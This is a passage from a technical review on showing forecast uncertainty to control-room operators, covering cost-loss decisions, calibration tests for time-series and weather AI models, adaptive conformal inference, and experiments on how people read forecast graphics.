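| 80 | 10 | 12.7 | 14.6 |

Waiting is still slightly better when late action costs 40, but the break-even point falls from 63 to about 42. These figures also assume that the update arrives on time and that the late remedy works. If the only remedy is to start up production, the operator can't use it one hour ahead, and waiting costs the full 15.9.

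In a preprint, Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts of summer temperatures in Stockholm. An imaginary organiser had to either cancel an event in advance or risk holding it on a day hotter than 70% of days. Over 2,760 days, the rule did better overall than always deciding early, always deciding late, or applying the basic rule to each forecast in turn. Applying the basic rule in turn did best in some settings where late cancellation was expensive, which Jewson and colleagues attribute mostly to noise. The later forecast removed only about 19% of the earlier one's error variance, compared with 89% for the power line.

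When forecasts arrive regularly, the user faces the same choice at every update. Regnier and Harr model this in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, where a site threatened by a hurricane has a decision every six hours and preparation costs rise as time runs out. They find the best policy by backward induction, which starts with the best choice at the last decision point, uses its expected cost to work out the choice before it, and continues back to the present. In their version of the rule, the user prepares if *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting. For the power line, with a perfect update and late action costing 40, the value of waiting is 15.9 − 6.4 = 9.5, so acting now is worthwhile only if it costs less than 6.4.

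Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones when people can adjust their decisions as information arrives. For the power line, short-range forecasts can do so if late action is cheap enough. An operator who knows only the six-hour interval cannot tell whether waiting is worthwhile, because that also depends on how much the next forecast will improve on the current one. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, argue that forecast providers should consider showing how forecasts are likely to change. For example, a dashboard could state that the one-hour forecast has a 90% chance of being within 9.3 points of the current one.

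### When uncertainty information has no value

A forecast is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions. For this reason, *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) questions whether calibration and sharpness are the properties that matter to users. Decision theorists measure the **value of information** as the difference between the expected result of the best choice with the information and that of the best choice without it.

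*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical car park that may freeze overnight. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. Salting costs 10 if the night stays above freezing and nothing if it freezes, while not salting costs 100 if it freezes. Salting therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of freezing is above a threshold of 10/110, or about 9.1%.

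| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.6% | Do not salt |
| 3 degrees | 4.8% | Do not salt |
| 4 degrees | 10.6% | Salt |
| 5 degrees | 15.9% | Salt |

A manager who sees only the mean forecast sees 5°C every night. The average chance of freezing is 8.0%, so this manager's best policy is never to salt, at an average cost of 8.0 a night. A manager who also sees the spread can salt only on the two riskier kinds of night, which lowers the average cost to 5.7. The uncertainty information is worth about 2.3 a night.

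With other costs, the uncertainty information would be worth nothing, because even a manager who read it perfectly would take the same action every night. If needless salting cost 30, the threshold would be 23%, above all four probabilities, and the manager should never salt. If it cost 0.5, the threshold would be below all four, and the manager should always salt.

A designer can run the same check before building a display by comparing operators' thresholds with the probabilities the model could plausibly issue. If a switching action has almost no downside, operators should take it at any realistic chance of an overload. Showing an interval will not change that decision, though it may still help with another, such as whether to call in extra staff.

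A forecast has the most relative value for users whose *C*/*L* equals the long-run frequency of the event, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. Without a forecast, these users would do equally well by always protecting or never protecting. CAWCR adds that a threshold chosen from past performance may deliver less than its potential value if conditions change.

### Scoring a display against a rational user

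Wu and colleagues use this calculation to create a scale for experiments. The *rational baseline*, at the bottom, is the score of an ideal user who knows how often each outcome occurs but doesn't see the display. The *rational benchmark*, at the top, is the score of the same user with the most informative display in the experiment. In the car-park example, these scores are −8.0 and −5.7. A participant who scores below the baseline may have learned nothing from the display or may have used what they learned badly.

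The gap between a participant's score and the benchmark can have three parts. *Information loss* comes from what the display omits and would affect even a perfect reader. It is 100% for the display that shows only the mean. *Belief loss* arises when people fail to respond differently to displays that show different risks. *Optimisation loss* arises when they respond differently but choose the wrong actions, because they misjudge the probabilities or weigh the costs badly.

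To separate the last two, an analyst looks at how often the event followed each of a participant's choices. Suppose a participant salts only on the two safer kinds of night. This is a terrible policy, but the choices distinguish safe nights from risky ones perfectly. Reversing every choice would give the best possible score, so all of the loss is optimisation loss.

The method can misclassify errors when people have only two options. A manager might read every display correctly but, out of caution, salt on all nights except the safest kind. This costs 6.9 a night instead of 5.7. Freezing occurs on 10.4% of the nights when the manager salts, so salting appears correct for those nights as a group. The method then counts the entire excess cost as a failure to distinguish the displays. Wu and colleagues suggest offering finer choices or asking people directly for their beliefs. If an operator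 estimates a 40% chance of overload when the display shows 16%, the operator has misread the display or doesn't believe it. If the operator answers 16% but refuses a remedy that is worth using above 10%, the problem is how they weigh the costs.

Stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to how well people decide. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2021), in which people decided whether to hire a player for a fantasy sports team. Participants' decisions were nearly optimal given the information they had extracted, but their probability estimates were much worse. Participants were not rewarded for these estimates, which concerned a quantity harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning.

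Comparison with a baseline can also make a result look less impressive. Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times and reported that with a 50-dot plot, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best expected payoff. In a reanalysis, Wu and colleagues calculated that a user who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would earn between 90% and 96% of the maximum, depending on the payoff scheme. Most participants' losses came from using the information badly, not from failing to notice differences between forecasts. The reanalysis relies on a new statistical model, and it could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs.

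### Scoring reliance on advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same approach to recommendations. They consider only cases where the AI's recommendation differs from what the person would have chosen alone. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which the person follows the AI. The appropriate level is that of a rational user who sees the case and both choices, the AI's and the person's, and knows how likely each is to be right. A person over-relies on the AI if their reliance level is above the appropriate one, and under-relies if it is below.

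A person can follow an AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. In a hypothetical example, an operator and an AI disagree 100 times, and following the AI has the better expected outcome in 70 of them. The operator also follows it 70 times, but only 50 of those are the right cases. The operator therefore makes the wrong choice 40 times, 20 by following the AI and 20 by overruling it. Guo and colleagues call the resulting loss *discrimination loss* and distinguish it from *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Telling this operator to trust the AI more or less would not solve the problem, but a display that shows when the AI is likely to be wrong might.

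Guo and colleagues measure both losses by their effect on the payoff. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right in every case, even relying on the AI far too much or too little lowers the payoff only slightly.

None of the three reanalysed experiments took place in a control room. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better that always following it beat the participants' performance in every condition, so they had little to contribute. In the second, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly (reliance loss). Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). In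 the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The framework assumes a choice between two recommendations, so it does not directly fit an operator who can start any amount of generation between the two. It also does not separate discrimination loss caused by misjudging the AI from loss caused by misjudging oneself.

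### When the costs are unclear

All of these calculations need a value for *L*, which operators may not have. Within a few minutes, they may have to protect equipment, keep customers supplied and avoid leaving the next shift with a weakened grid. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that rational benchmarks suit "small-world" problems, in which people know the goals, options and possible outcomes. In their view, the framework of Guo and colleagues works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled".

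Their example is a hiker who follows an assistant's correct advice about which path is shorter, gets caught in a storm on a path without shelter, and is injured. Distance was not the only thing that mattered. Similarly, a switching action might keep one line below its limit while leaving the grid less able to withstand the next fault. If *C* omitted that risk, the benchmark would reward the operator for taking the action. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, who designed a wind-power trading game, also note in *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* that decisions under uncertainty involve more than calculating costs and probabilities.

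Wu and colleagues reply that their framework is a standard for judging the decisions of people who do not act like the rational user, not a theory of how people decide. This answers the complaint that real operators don't calculate expected costs, but it does not fully answer Benk and Sokol's point that in some situations nobody can specify the standard.

Rough cost estimates are often enough, however. At a 16% chance of overload, acting is better than doing nothing if an overload would cost more than about 6.3 times as much as the remedy, so an operator can choose between the two without knowing whether the ratio is 20 or 200. When the costs are close to a break-even point, the choice is harder but matters less. If late action costs 40 units, for example, choosing wrongly with the line's real one-hour forecast costs only 0.4 units on average. Lack of time is also less of a problem if a control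 room sets its thresholds in advance. Benk and Sokol themselves describe rules adopted beforehand as a common way to reduce the burden of later decisions.

If people disagree about the goals, researchers can score each display design under several payoff schemes and check whether the same one performs best every time. In the bus study, Wu and colleagues found that text giving a 60% probability performed best under two of the three schemes, while text giving an 85% probability performed best under the third.

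## Tests of whether the displayed confidence is correct

The cost-loss rule assumes that the probability on the display is calibrated. An operator cannot check this by looking at the display, because a band that is too narrow looks the same as a correct one. Someone has to compare many past forecasts with what happened, and which errors they find depends largely on how they group the forecasts.

### How models produce an interval

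Time-series foundation models are large models trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts them by their output. Some output the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Others assign a probability to each of many narrow ranges of values, predict quantiles directly, or generate whole paths that the series could follow.

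A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes should fall, so the 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% band. Developers train a model to predict the 95% quantile by penalizing low predictions more than high ones. Each point the outcome lands above the prediction adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each point below adds 0.05. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is the value that outcomes exceed 5% of the time. The foundation models in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) output only the quantiles from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, so the widest band they provide directly is 80%. A dashboard that shows a 90% or 95% band needs another method to calculate the edges.

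Forecasts can also become overconfident at long horizons. Many foundation models forecast a limited number of steps at a time, so the software feeds their forecasts back in as input to reach further. If it feeds back only the median, later forecasts don't account for the uncertainty in earlier ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies, feeding back each quantile separately and feeding back random draws. All the models extended in these ways were still overconfident at long range. With the separate-quantile method and runs of 16 or 32 steps, coverage often fell short of the stated level by more than 15 percentage points. Models that forecast the whole period in one run tended to do better.

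For a Gaussian process, the developer specifies how closely values at neighbouring inputs should resemble each other, and the model returns a mean and a variance for any new input. The variance grows with distance from the training examples, so the uncertainty band widens in unfamiliar conditions. Conformal prediction, described below, adds a band to any model's output by measuring that model's past errors.

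### Coverage, reliability diagrams, width and scores

The basic test is to count, separately for each lead time, how often outcomes fell inside, above and below the band. *$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a foundation model of that name, points out that a band can have the right coverage while both of its edges are off in the same direction. If 1% of outcomes fall below a 90% band and 9% above it, the coverage is exactly 90%, but a grid operator will see loadings above the upper edge almost twice as often as the 5% that the label implies.

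To test stated probabilities with a reliability diagram, the analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots the stated probability against the observed frequency. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. Suppose a model gave a 16% chance of overload 200 times and 46 overloads followed, or 23%. If the forecasts were independent, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency by about 2.6 percentage points, so the model is probably overconfident. Small probabilities need far more data because overloads are rare. Even 1,000 forecasts would produce only about one overload if a stated chance of 0.1% were correct, and about seven if the true chance were 0.7%.

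Analysts also measure sharpness. A *proper score* combines it with calibration in such a way that a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true distribution. For a 90% band, the interval score is the band's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The table gives average scores for four hypothetical models of the power line, assuming normal errors:

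| True standard deviation of errors | Standard deviation shown | Width of 90% band | Average penalty for misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 points | 26.3 | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| 8 points | 6 points | 19.7 | 16.7 | 36.5 |
| 8 points | 12 points | 39.5 | 0.7 | 40.2 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41.3 |

Among the three models with the same errors, the calibrated one scores best. But the overconfident model in the second row scores better than the calibrated model in the last row because its forecasts are more accurate. A good score is therefore not evidence of calibration. Adler and colleagues show this with real blood glucose data, where a common score of this type ranks a classical statistical model as the best calibrated, but a direct measure of calibration does not.

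The *probabilistic calibration error* directly measures whether the displayed confidence is correct. For each predicted quantile from 10% to 90%, the analyst finds the share of outcomes that fell below it, then averages the gaps between these shares and the quantiles' stated percentages. An error of 0.05 means the two differ by 5 percentage points on average.

### Three 90% bands that are right only on average

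Chatfield warns that the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of intervals. This matters for a dashboard that shows a 90% band for each of the next 24 hours. If coverage is exactly 90% at every hour and errors are independent, the chance that the loading stays inside the band all day is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Errors that persist from hour to hour raise this figure, to 90% at most. An operator who wants to know whether the loading will stay within a band all day needs one calculated for the whole day's curve.

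If errors are independent and normal, a band that contains the whole path 90% of the time needs 99.6% coverage at each hour, which makes it about 1.7 times as wide as a band with 90% coverage at each hour. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a method for building such bands but says nobody has evaluated it on foundation models. If the model generates paths, a developer can at least count how many leave the band at some point.

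**Calm and stormy hours.** Suppose the band covers 95% of outcomes in calm hours and 45% in the stormiest 10% of hours. Its average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. For the power line, this would happen if the display always assumed a standard deviation of 6 points, but the true figure was about 5 in calm hours and 16.5 in storms. The display would show a 16% chance of overload in both, but the true chance would be about 12% in calm hours and 36% in storms, when the operator is most likely to need the forecast.

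Real models can also have errors that cancel out in the average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* gives two examples in which the usual tests showed little error. When one model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When another predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. The models had opposite errors when they predicted low pollution or free-flowing traffic.

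**Lead time.** A developer might give the power line the same band, ±7 points, at every lead time. With the standard deviations used earlier, the coverage would be:

| Hours ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | |
| Coverage of a ±7 band | 99.95% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 88.8% | 82.2% | 75.7% | 90% |

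The top of this band at six hours is 101%, and 12% of loadings would exceed it instead of 5%. Coverage can also rise and fall along the horizon. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested a model called Moirai-Small on hourly forecasts of Seattle traffic speeds. With all 48 lead times pooled, the model's average gap in coverage was only 0.8 percentage points, but its coverage varied with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 points.

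Developers often try to repair a miscalibrated model by relabelling its quantiles. If only 77% of outcomes fall inside a 90% band, the software can label a pair of quantiles further apart as the 90% band instead. However, a single relabelling moves coverage in the same direction at every lead time. Widening the ±7 band to correct it at six hours would make it even wider than needed at one hour. The same study proves that some error must remain whenever coverage is too high at some lead times and too low at others. For the Seattle forecasts, relabelling increased the average error at individual lead times from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

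### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction sets the band's width from a pool of past errors. With 1,000 past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the 90% band is the new forecast plus or minus the 900th error. The band has the stated coverage if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if, for example, the past errors come from a calm month and the new case is a storm.

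Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the band respond to its own misses. For a 90% band, the method works as follows:

1. Set the target miss rate, α, to 10%, and start a working miss rate, α*ₜ*, at the same value.
2. Draw the band so that its half-width is the (1 − α*ₜ*) quantile of past errors.
3. When the outcome arrives, record err*ₜ* = 1 if it fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside.
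4. Update the working rate and return to step 2:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

The step size γ controls how fast the band reacts. A large value makes it swing between too wide and too narrow, and a small value makes it behave like a fixed band. With the value of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next band, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

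Their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, however conditions change. After *T* forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T*γ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the settings above, this is 181/*T*. Over a year of hourly forecasts it comes to about 2 percentage points, so between 8% and 12% of outcomes will fall outside the band. Over a single day the limit is far above 100%, and it rules out nothing.

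The same algebra gives a tighter limit on misses alone. The number of misses since the method started can exceed the expected tenth by at most 21. This still allows 23 misses in the first 24 hours. After the 23rd miss in a row, the working rate is below zero and the method makes the band infinitely wide. A dashboard can't usefully draw such a band, but if the designer caps its width, the guarantee no longer holds.

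The band can respond slowly, as in the earlier storm example. The six-hour band starts at ±9.9 points, but a 90% band during the storm would need to be about ±27. If the pool of errors stays the same, ten misses in a row widen the band only to ±11.5. A run of hits during a calm spell beforehand would leave the band even narrower when the storm begins. Each correction is also delayed because the outcome of a six-hour forecast isn't known until six hours later.

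Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility. They showed results for four stocks, which they picked from twelve because a fixed band had clearly failed on them. Over moving windows of 500 trading days (about two years), the adaptive band's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Windows this long can test the claim about long-run coverage, but they could hide a week of poor coverage.

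Later papers acknowledge the limitation. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it applies only to the average over the data stream. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) describes existing adaptive methods as reactive and proposes one that tries to anticipate changes. This could help with a forecast storm, but not with a sudden equipment failure.

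### Foundation models in changed conditions

Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets, including blood glucose, heart rate and crime, and found them fairly well calibrated. The calibration error was generally near or below 5 percentage points, except on patent data, and for some datasets it stayed that low 64 steps ahead. For short forecasts, the models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. They left the effect of changing conditions to future research.

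*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and found larger calibration problems. The calibration error was on average 40% larger when measured separately at each lead time than when all lead times were pooled. The 80% interval from the worst model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

In the same study, relabelling fitted on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error on later forecasts by 37%. The reduction was 67% when the fitting data were drawn at random from the whole period, probably because those data resembled the test period more closely. Operators have only past data to work with, so a developer who reports results from a random split will make the displayed band look more dependable than it is.

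Sudden changes can also make bands too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 80–83% of outcomes on average, but 58–92% in individual scenarios. In the scenario with an abrupt structural break, they covered 83–89%. The classical methods' intervals covered 97% or more in that scenario and were about twice as wide, because the break inflated the methods' variance estimates. An operator using one of these methods would have seen a safe but rather uninformative band.

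*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) checked the 90% intervals of three foundation models in different traffic conditions. Coverage dropped moderately in congestion and severely in the transitions between free flow and congestion. The average hides these drops because most of the data comes from free-flowing traffic. When traffic is close to breaking down, cars will probably either keep moving or slow to a crawl, so the future speed has two likely values with little between them. The models put a single interval in the middle. Making that interval slightly wider would not show an operator that there are two likely outcomes.

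### AI weather ensembles and extremes

Meteorologists commonly test an ensemble with the *spread-skill ratio*, which compares the spread of its members with the error of their average. A ratio of 1 suggests that the spread is right, and a lower ratio suggests overconfidence. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, reports a ratio of 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 at five days for the IFS, a leading physics-based ensemble. If errors were normally distributed, its 90% band would contain only about 70–75% of outcomes at short lead times and 85% at five days. Most misses were on the warm side, which is the dangerous side in a heatwave. The AI ensembles appeared well calibrated, except for one that was slightly too narrow when it predicted a large spread.

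Other AI ensembles have different weaknesses:

- *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 overall, but the ensemble was too wide at first, too narrow from 24 to 200 hours ahead, and then gradually approached the right spread.
- *U-Cast* (2026) tested its ensemble from 732 starting dates in 2020 and found it overconfident at short to medium lead times, particularly for pressure and surface wind.
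- *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports ratios close to 1 at every lead time for its model, FGN.

The last of these studies also used the cost-loss model to measure the value of forecasts for temperatures and wind speeds above the 99.99th percentile. FGN matched GenCast, an earlier AI ensemble, on temperature and beat it on wind. This helps compare the two models, but one model's forecasts can be more valuable than another's even if its stated probabilities are wrong. Calibration is also hard to judge for events this rare because there are few cases.

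A *rank histogram* gives more detail than the spread-skill ratio. The analyst sorts the ensemble members by value and records where the outcome falls among them. Every position should be equally common, so an excess at both ends suggests the ensemble is too narrow. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the two end positions contained 3.1–5.5% of cases one day ahead and 4.6–5.2% ten days ahead, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

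Both tests can lead to the wrong repair. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes an ensemble whose spread was smaller than its error and whose histogram had an excess at both ends. A developer would normally widen such an ensemble, but its members were too far from the long-term average, and pulling them towards it fixed the calibration while reducing the spread. The foundation models that predicted pollution and congestion too strongly had a similar fault. Widening a band can restore its coverage, but the operator would still see exaggerated highs and lows.

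### A hydrogen-leak forecast with an independent shutdown

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) proposes a forecasting system for control rooms that supervise the refuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air, and a leak can develop within seconds in the enclosed space around a ship's tank connection. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours.

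The system has two stages:

1. Seven small neural networks estimate the rate of the leak from 29 sensors. They use readings from the first ten seconds after any sensor detects hydrogen, and the system then holds their average estimate fixed.
2. A Gaussian process takes this rate, the time and a position in the space, and forecasts the concentration there with an interval.

Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on 22 physical releases and 10 simulated ones in a channel 5.8 metres long. The first stage had a mean absolute error of 0.052 grams per second for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. However, it severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which there were few examples.

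The second stage had a mean absolute error of 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen concentration when given the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when given the first stage's estimate. Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable and compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' accuracy of about 1 point. An operator would also want to compare the error with hydrogen's lower flammability limit of 4%, because 2.5 points is more than half of that limit.

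They tested the second stage's intervals on 14,694 readings from four releases that they had kept out of training:

| Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Average width (percentage points of hydrogen) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

Flehmig and colleagues call the estimates well calibrated and the excess coverage mild. However, 88% of outcomes fall within the 50% interval, which is a large excess. They argue that too much caution is safer than too little, and their alternative model, which assumed normal errors on a logarithmic scale, was overconfident for large leaks. But intervals that are too wide can also make a danger look less likely than it is. Suppose the forecast is 6% hydrogen and the errors are normal with a true standard deviation of 1 point. The chance of exceeding the 4% limit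 is then about 98%, whereas a display that assumed a standard deviation of 2 points would show only 84%.

The number of readings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there were only four leaks and readings from the same leak are closely related. The Gaussian process treats the estimated leak rate as exact. If the first stage underestimates a large leak, the whole band shifts down, and its width does not reflect the uncertainty in the rate. Disagreement among the seven networks can raise a separate warning, but all seven were trained on the same few large leaks and could make the same error. Flehmig and colleagues report coverage for the second stage but not for the combined output of both stages, which an operator would see.

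The design limits the consequences of such errors by keeping the forecast separate from the emergency shutdown. Conventional, non-AI logic closes the valves when sensors detect hydrogen above the flammability limit, whatever the forecast shows. As the predicted concentration approaches the limit, the AI system only recommends steps such as slowing the refuelling or starting ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. A forecast that is too low can make the operator miss the chance to act early, but it does not disable the shutdown.

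Flehmig and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept and say operators would need training to interpret the uncertainty. They did not test the display with operators, so its effect on situational awareness, the benefit named in the paper's full title, is still unmeasured.

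## Controlled experiments on how people read forecast graphics

A calibrated interval helps operators only if they know what it means. Researchers have tested how well people understand forecast graphics in controlled experiments, mostly by showing members of the public weather or disease forecasts. Some experiments measured how accurately people read a graphic, and others measured what people decided after seeing it. A display can improve one without changing the other.

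### Mistaking uncertainty for a definite quantity

The **deterministic construal error** is reading a picture of uncertainty as a picture of a definite quantity. For the power line, an operator might see the band from 84% to 104% and think the loading will swing between those two values. The operator would then think an overload is certain, although its forecast probability is 16%.

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe a reading error they discovered by accident. They had shown people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that should contain the outcome with 80% probability. Although a prominent key defined each number, 36% of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low.

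Joslyn and Savelli then tried to prevent the error by changing the graphic. They drew the bracket with broken lines, replaced it with a bar that had blurred ends, turned it around, moved the key inside the graphic and added a line showing the real change from day to night. None of these changes solved the problem. Some participants made the error even when the forecast gave one temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to do arithmetic to make it. When the researchers removed the graphic and gave the information as text, 94% of participants identified the forecast high and low correctly.

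The researchers propose that people replace a hard interpretation, which involves many possible outcomes and their probabilities, with an easier one that involves a single outcome. This is most likely when experience has taught them to expect definite quantities. Weather websites often show daily highs and lows, so participants expected to see them. Similarly, if one chart on a dashboard uses a shaded band for the permitted operating range, an operator may mistake a prediction interval on the next chart for a permitted range.

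Many studies cannot detect this error because the researchers tell participants that the graphic shows uncertainty. A question such as "How likely is it that the temperature will fall below freezing?" also reveals this. Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what the graphic means before explaining it. They also recommend showing each design to different people, because someone who has learned from one graphic that it shows uncertainty will apply that knowledge to the next. Most of the experiments described below explained their charts in advance, so their results apply to people who already know what the charts show.

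Of the proposed remedies, text has the strongest evidence, but readers can misunderstand it too. When researchers showed Germans a forecast with a 30% chance of rain, most took it to mean rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Operators could misread a label such as "16% overload" in a similar way, so it should name the event and the time. Other suggestions are to avoid colours that people associate with warnings, not to emphasise the median, and to keep uncertainty separate from other quantities. Some designers recommend edges that fade out, but the bar with blurred ends did not reduce the error. Animated outcomes and ensemble lines may help because they show uncertainty as variation between outcomes rather than as a colour or width.

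### Hurricane cones and ensemble lines

In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues compared five hurricane displays: three versions of the forecast cone, an ensemble of possible tracks, and a single track with no uncertainty. About 200 participants judged the damage to oil rigs 24 and 48 hours ahead. According to Joslyn and Savelli, only people who saw a cone or an ensemble inferred that the damage would increase over time. None of the displays contained information about changes in damage.

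In this and later experiments, people also expected a larger and more damaging storm when they saw the usual cone than an ensemble. This is probably because the cone's border widens with lead time, which looks like a growing storm. Operators could similarly read a widening band on a chart as a worsening disturbance when only the forecast's uncertainty is growing.

Ensemble lines reduce this misreading but lead people to expect more damage at a place if one of the lines happens to pass through it. The lines are only samples of the possible tracks, so a place between two lines may face almost the same risk. An operator viewing an ensemble for the power line would make the equivalent mistake by preparing for an overload at 17:40 because one forecast line peaks then.

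### How many forecasts to show

Earlier research on COVID-19 charts found that people trusted the forecasts more and predicted the trend better when a chart showed more of them, with little further gain beyond six to nine. But extreme forecasts could reduce trust and make the chart harder to interpret. Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024) summarise these findings in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* and point out that decision makers often need to see the worst case. Removing extreme forecasts to increase trust may therefore hide the information an operator most needs.

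*Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to condense a large set of forecasts in two online experiments, with 711 and 400 participants. Each participant saw one type of chart for five real sets of COVID-19 forecasts, which the researchers described as forecasts for "a type of disease". They marked the number of deaths they expected in four weeks and the range they thought possible. They also rated their trust in the chart, their surprise at the actual outcome and the effort the task took. The researchers analysed 14 measures in total.

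The table shows some results from the first experiment. The chances in the third column come from converting the coefficients of the study's statistical model into probabilities for a typical participant and case.

| Display | Error in the expected number, compared with all lines | Chance that the person's range contained the outcome | Surprise, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast only | 5% larger | 16% | 57 |
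| 95% band | 4% larger | 37% | 53 |
| All forecast lines | – | 52% | 47 |
| One line from each of eight clusters | 16% smaller | 60% | 38 |

The clustered lines gave the most accurate estimates and the least surprise. Their advantage over all the lines in the third column could be due to chance, as could the small differences in error in the first two rows. The clustered lines also reduced error by 11% and surprise by about 9 points in the second experiment. They appeared to reduce effort in the first experiment but not in the second. Zou and colleagues attribute the first result to having recruited the clustered-lines group several weeks after the others.

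No design was best on every measure. People were most likely to state a range that contained the outcome when they saw a chart of merged trajectories, which groups similar forecasts at each time step and draws the paths between groups. The estimated chance was about 70%, compared with 50% with a chart of all the lines. But the ranges were also 27% wider, the same tradeoff between coverage and sharpness that occurs with a model's own intervals. People also rated the merged chart about a third of a point lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

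The choice of cases also favoured displays that made people expect a wide range. In one of the five cases, the outcome fell outside the forecasters' 95% interval, and in three others it contrasted with the forecasts. The forecasts and the outcome agreed in only one case, where all the designs did fairly well. Calibrated forecasts would produce far fewer surprises, so the clustered lines might have a smaller advantage on a well-tested dashboard. The researchers also chose by eye among random selections of lines to get an even spread, which would be impractical on a chart that updates every five minutes.

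Matzen and colleagues let people choose how many forecasts to see. They asked 192 online workers to play a grid operator who had to switch off a circuit if wind speeds were likely to exceed 50 miles per hour, because a fallen line could start a wildfire. Each of the 34 trials began with one forecast, and participants could add up to 19 more by clicking a button.

In the version with free forecasts, a correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous winds cost 10 cents. If *p* is the chance of dangerous winds, switching off earns 5*p* − 2 cents on average and leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* cents. These are equal when *p* is 35%, so participants should have switched off when the chance was higher than that.

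When forecasts were free, people typically viewed five or six. They viewed more when 25% or 50% of the forecasts crossed the limit than when the answer was obvious. The researchers also varied whether the first forecast was the highest, the lowest or close to the average, but this had no significant effect on decisions.

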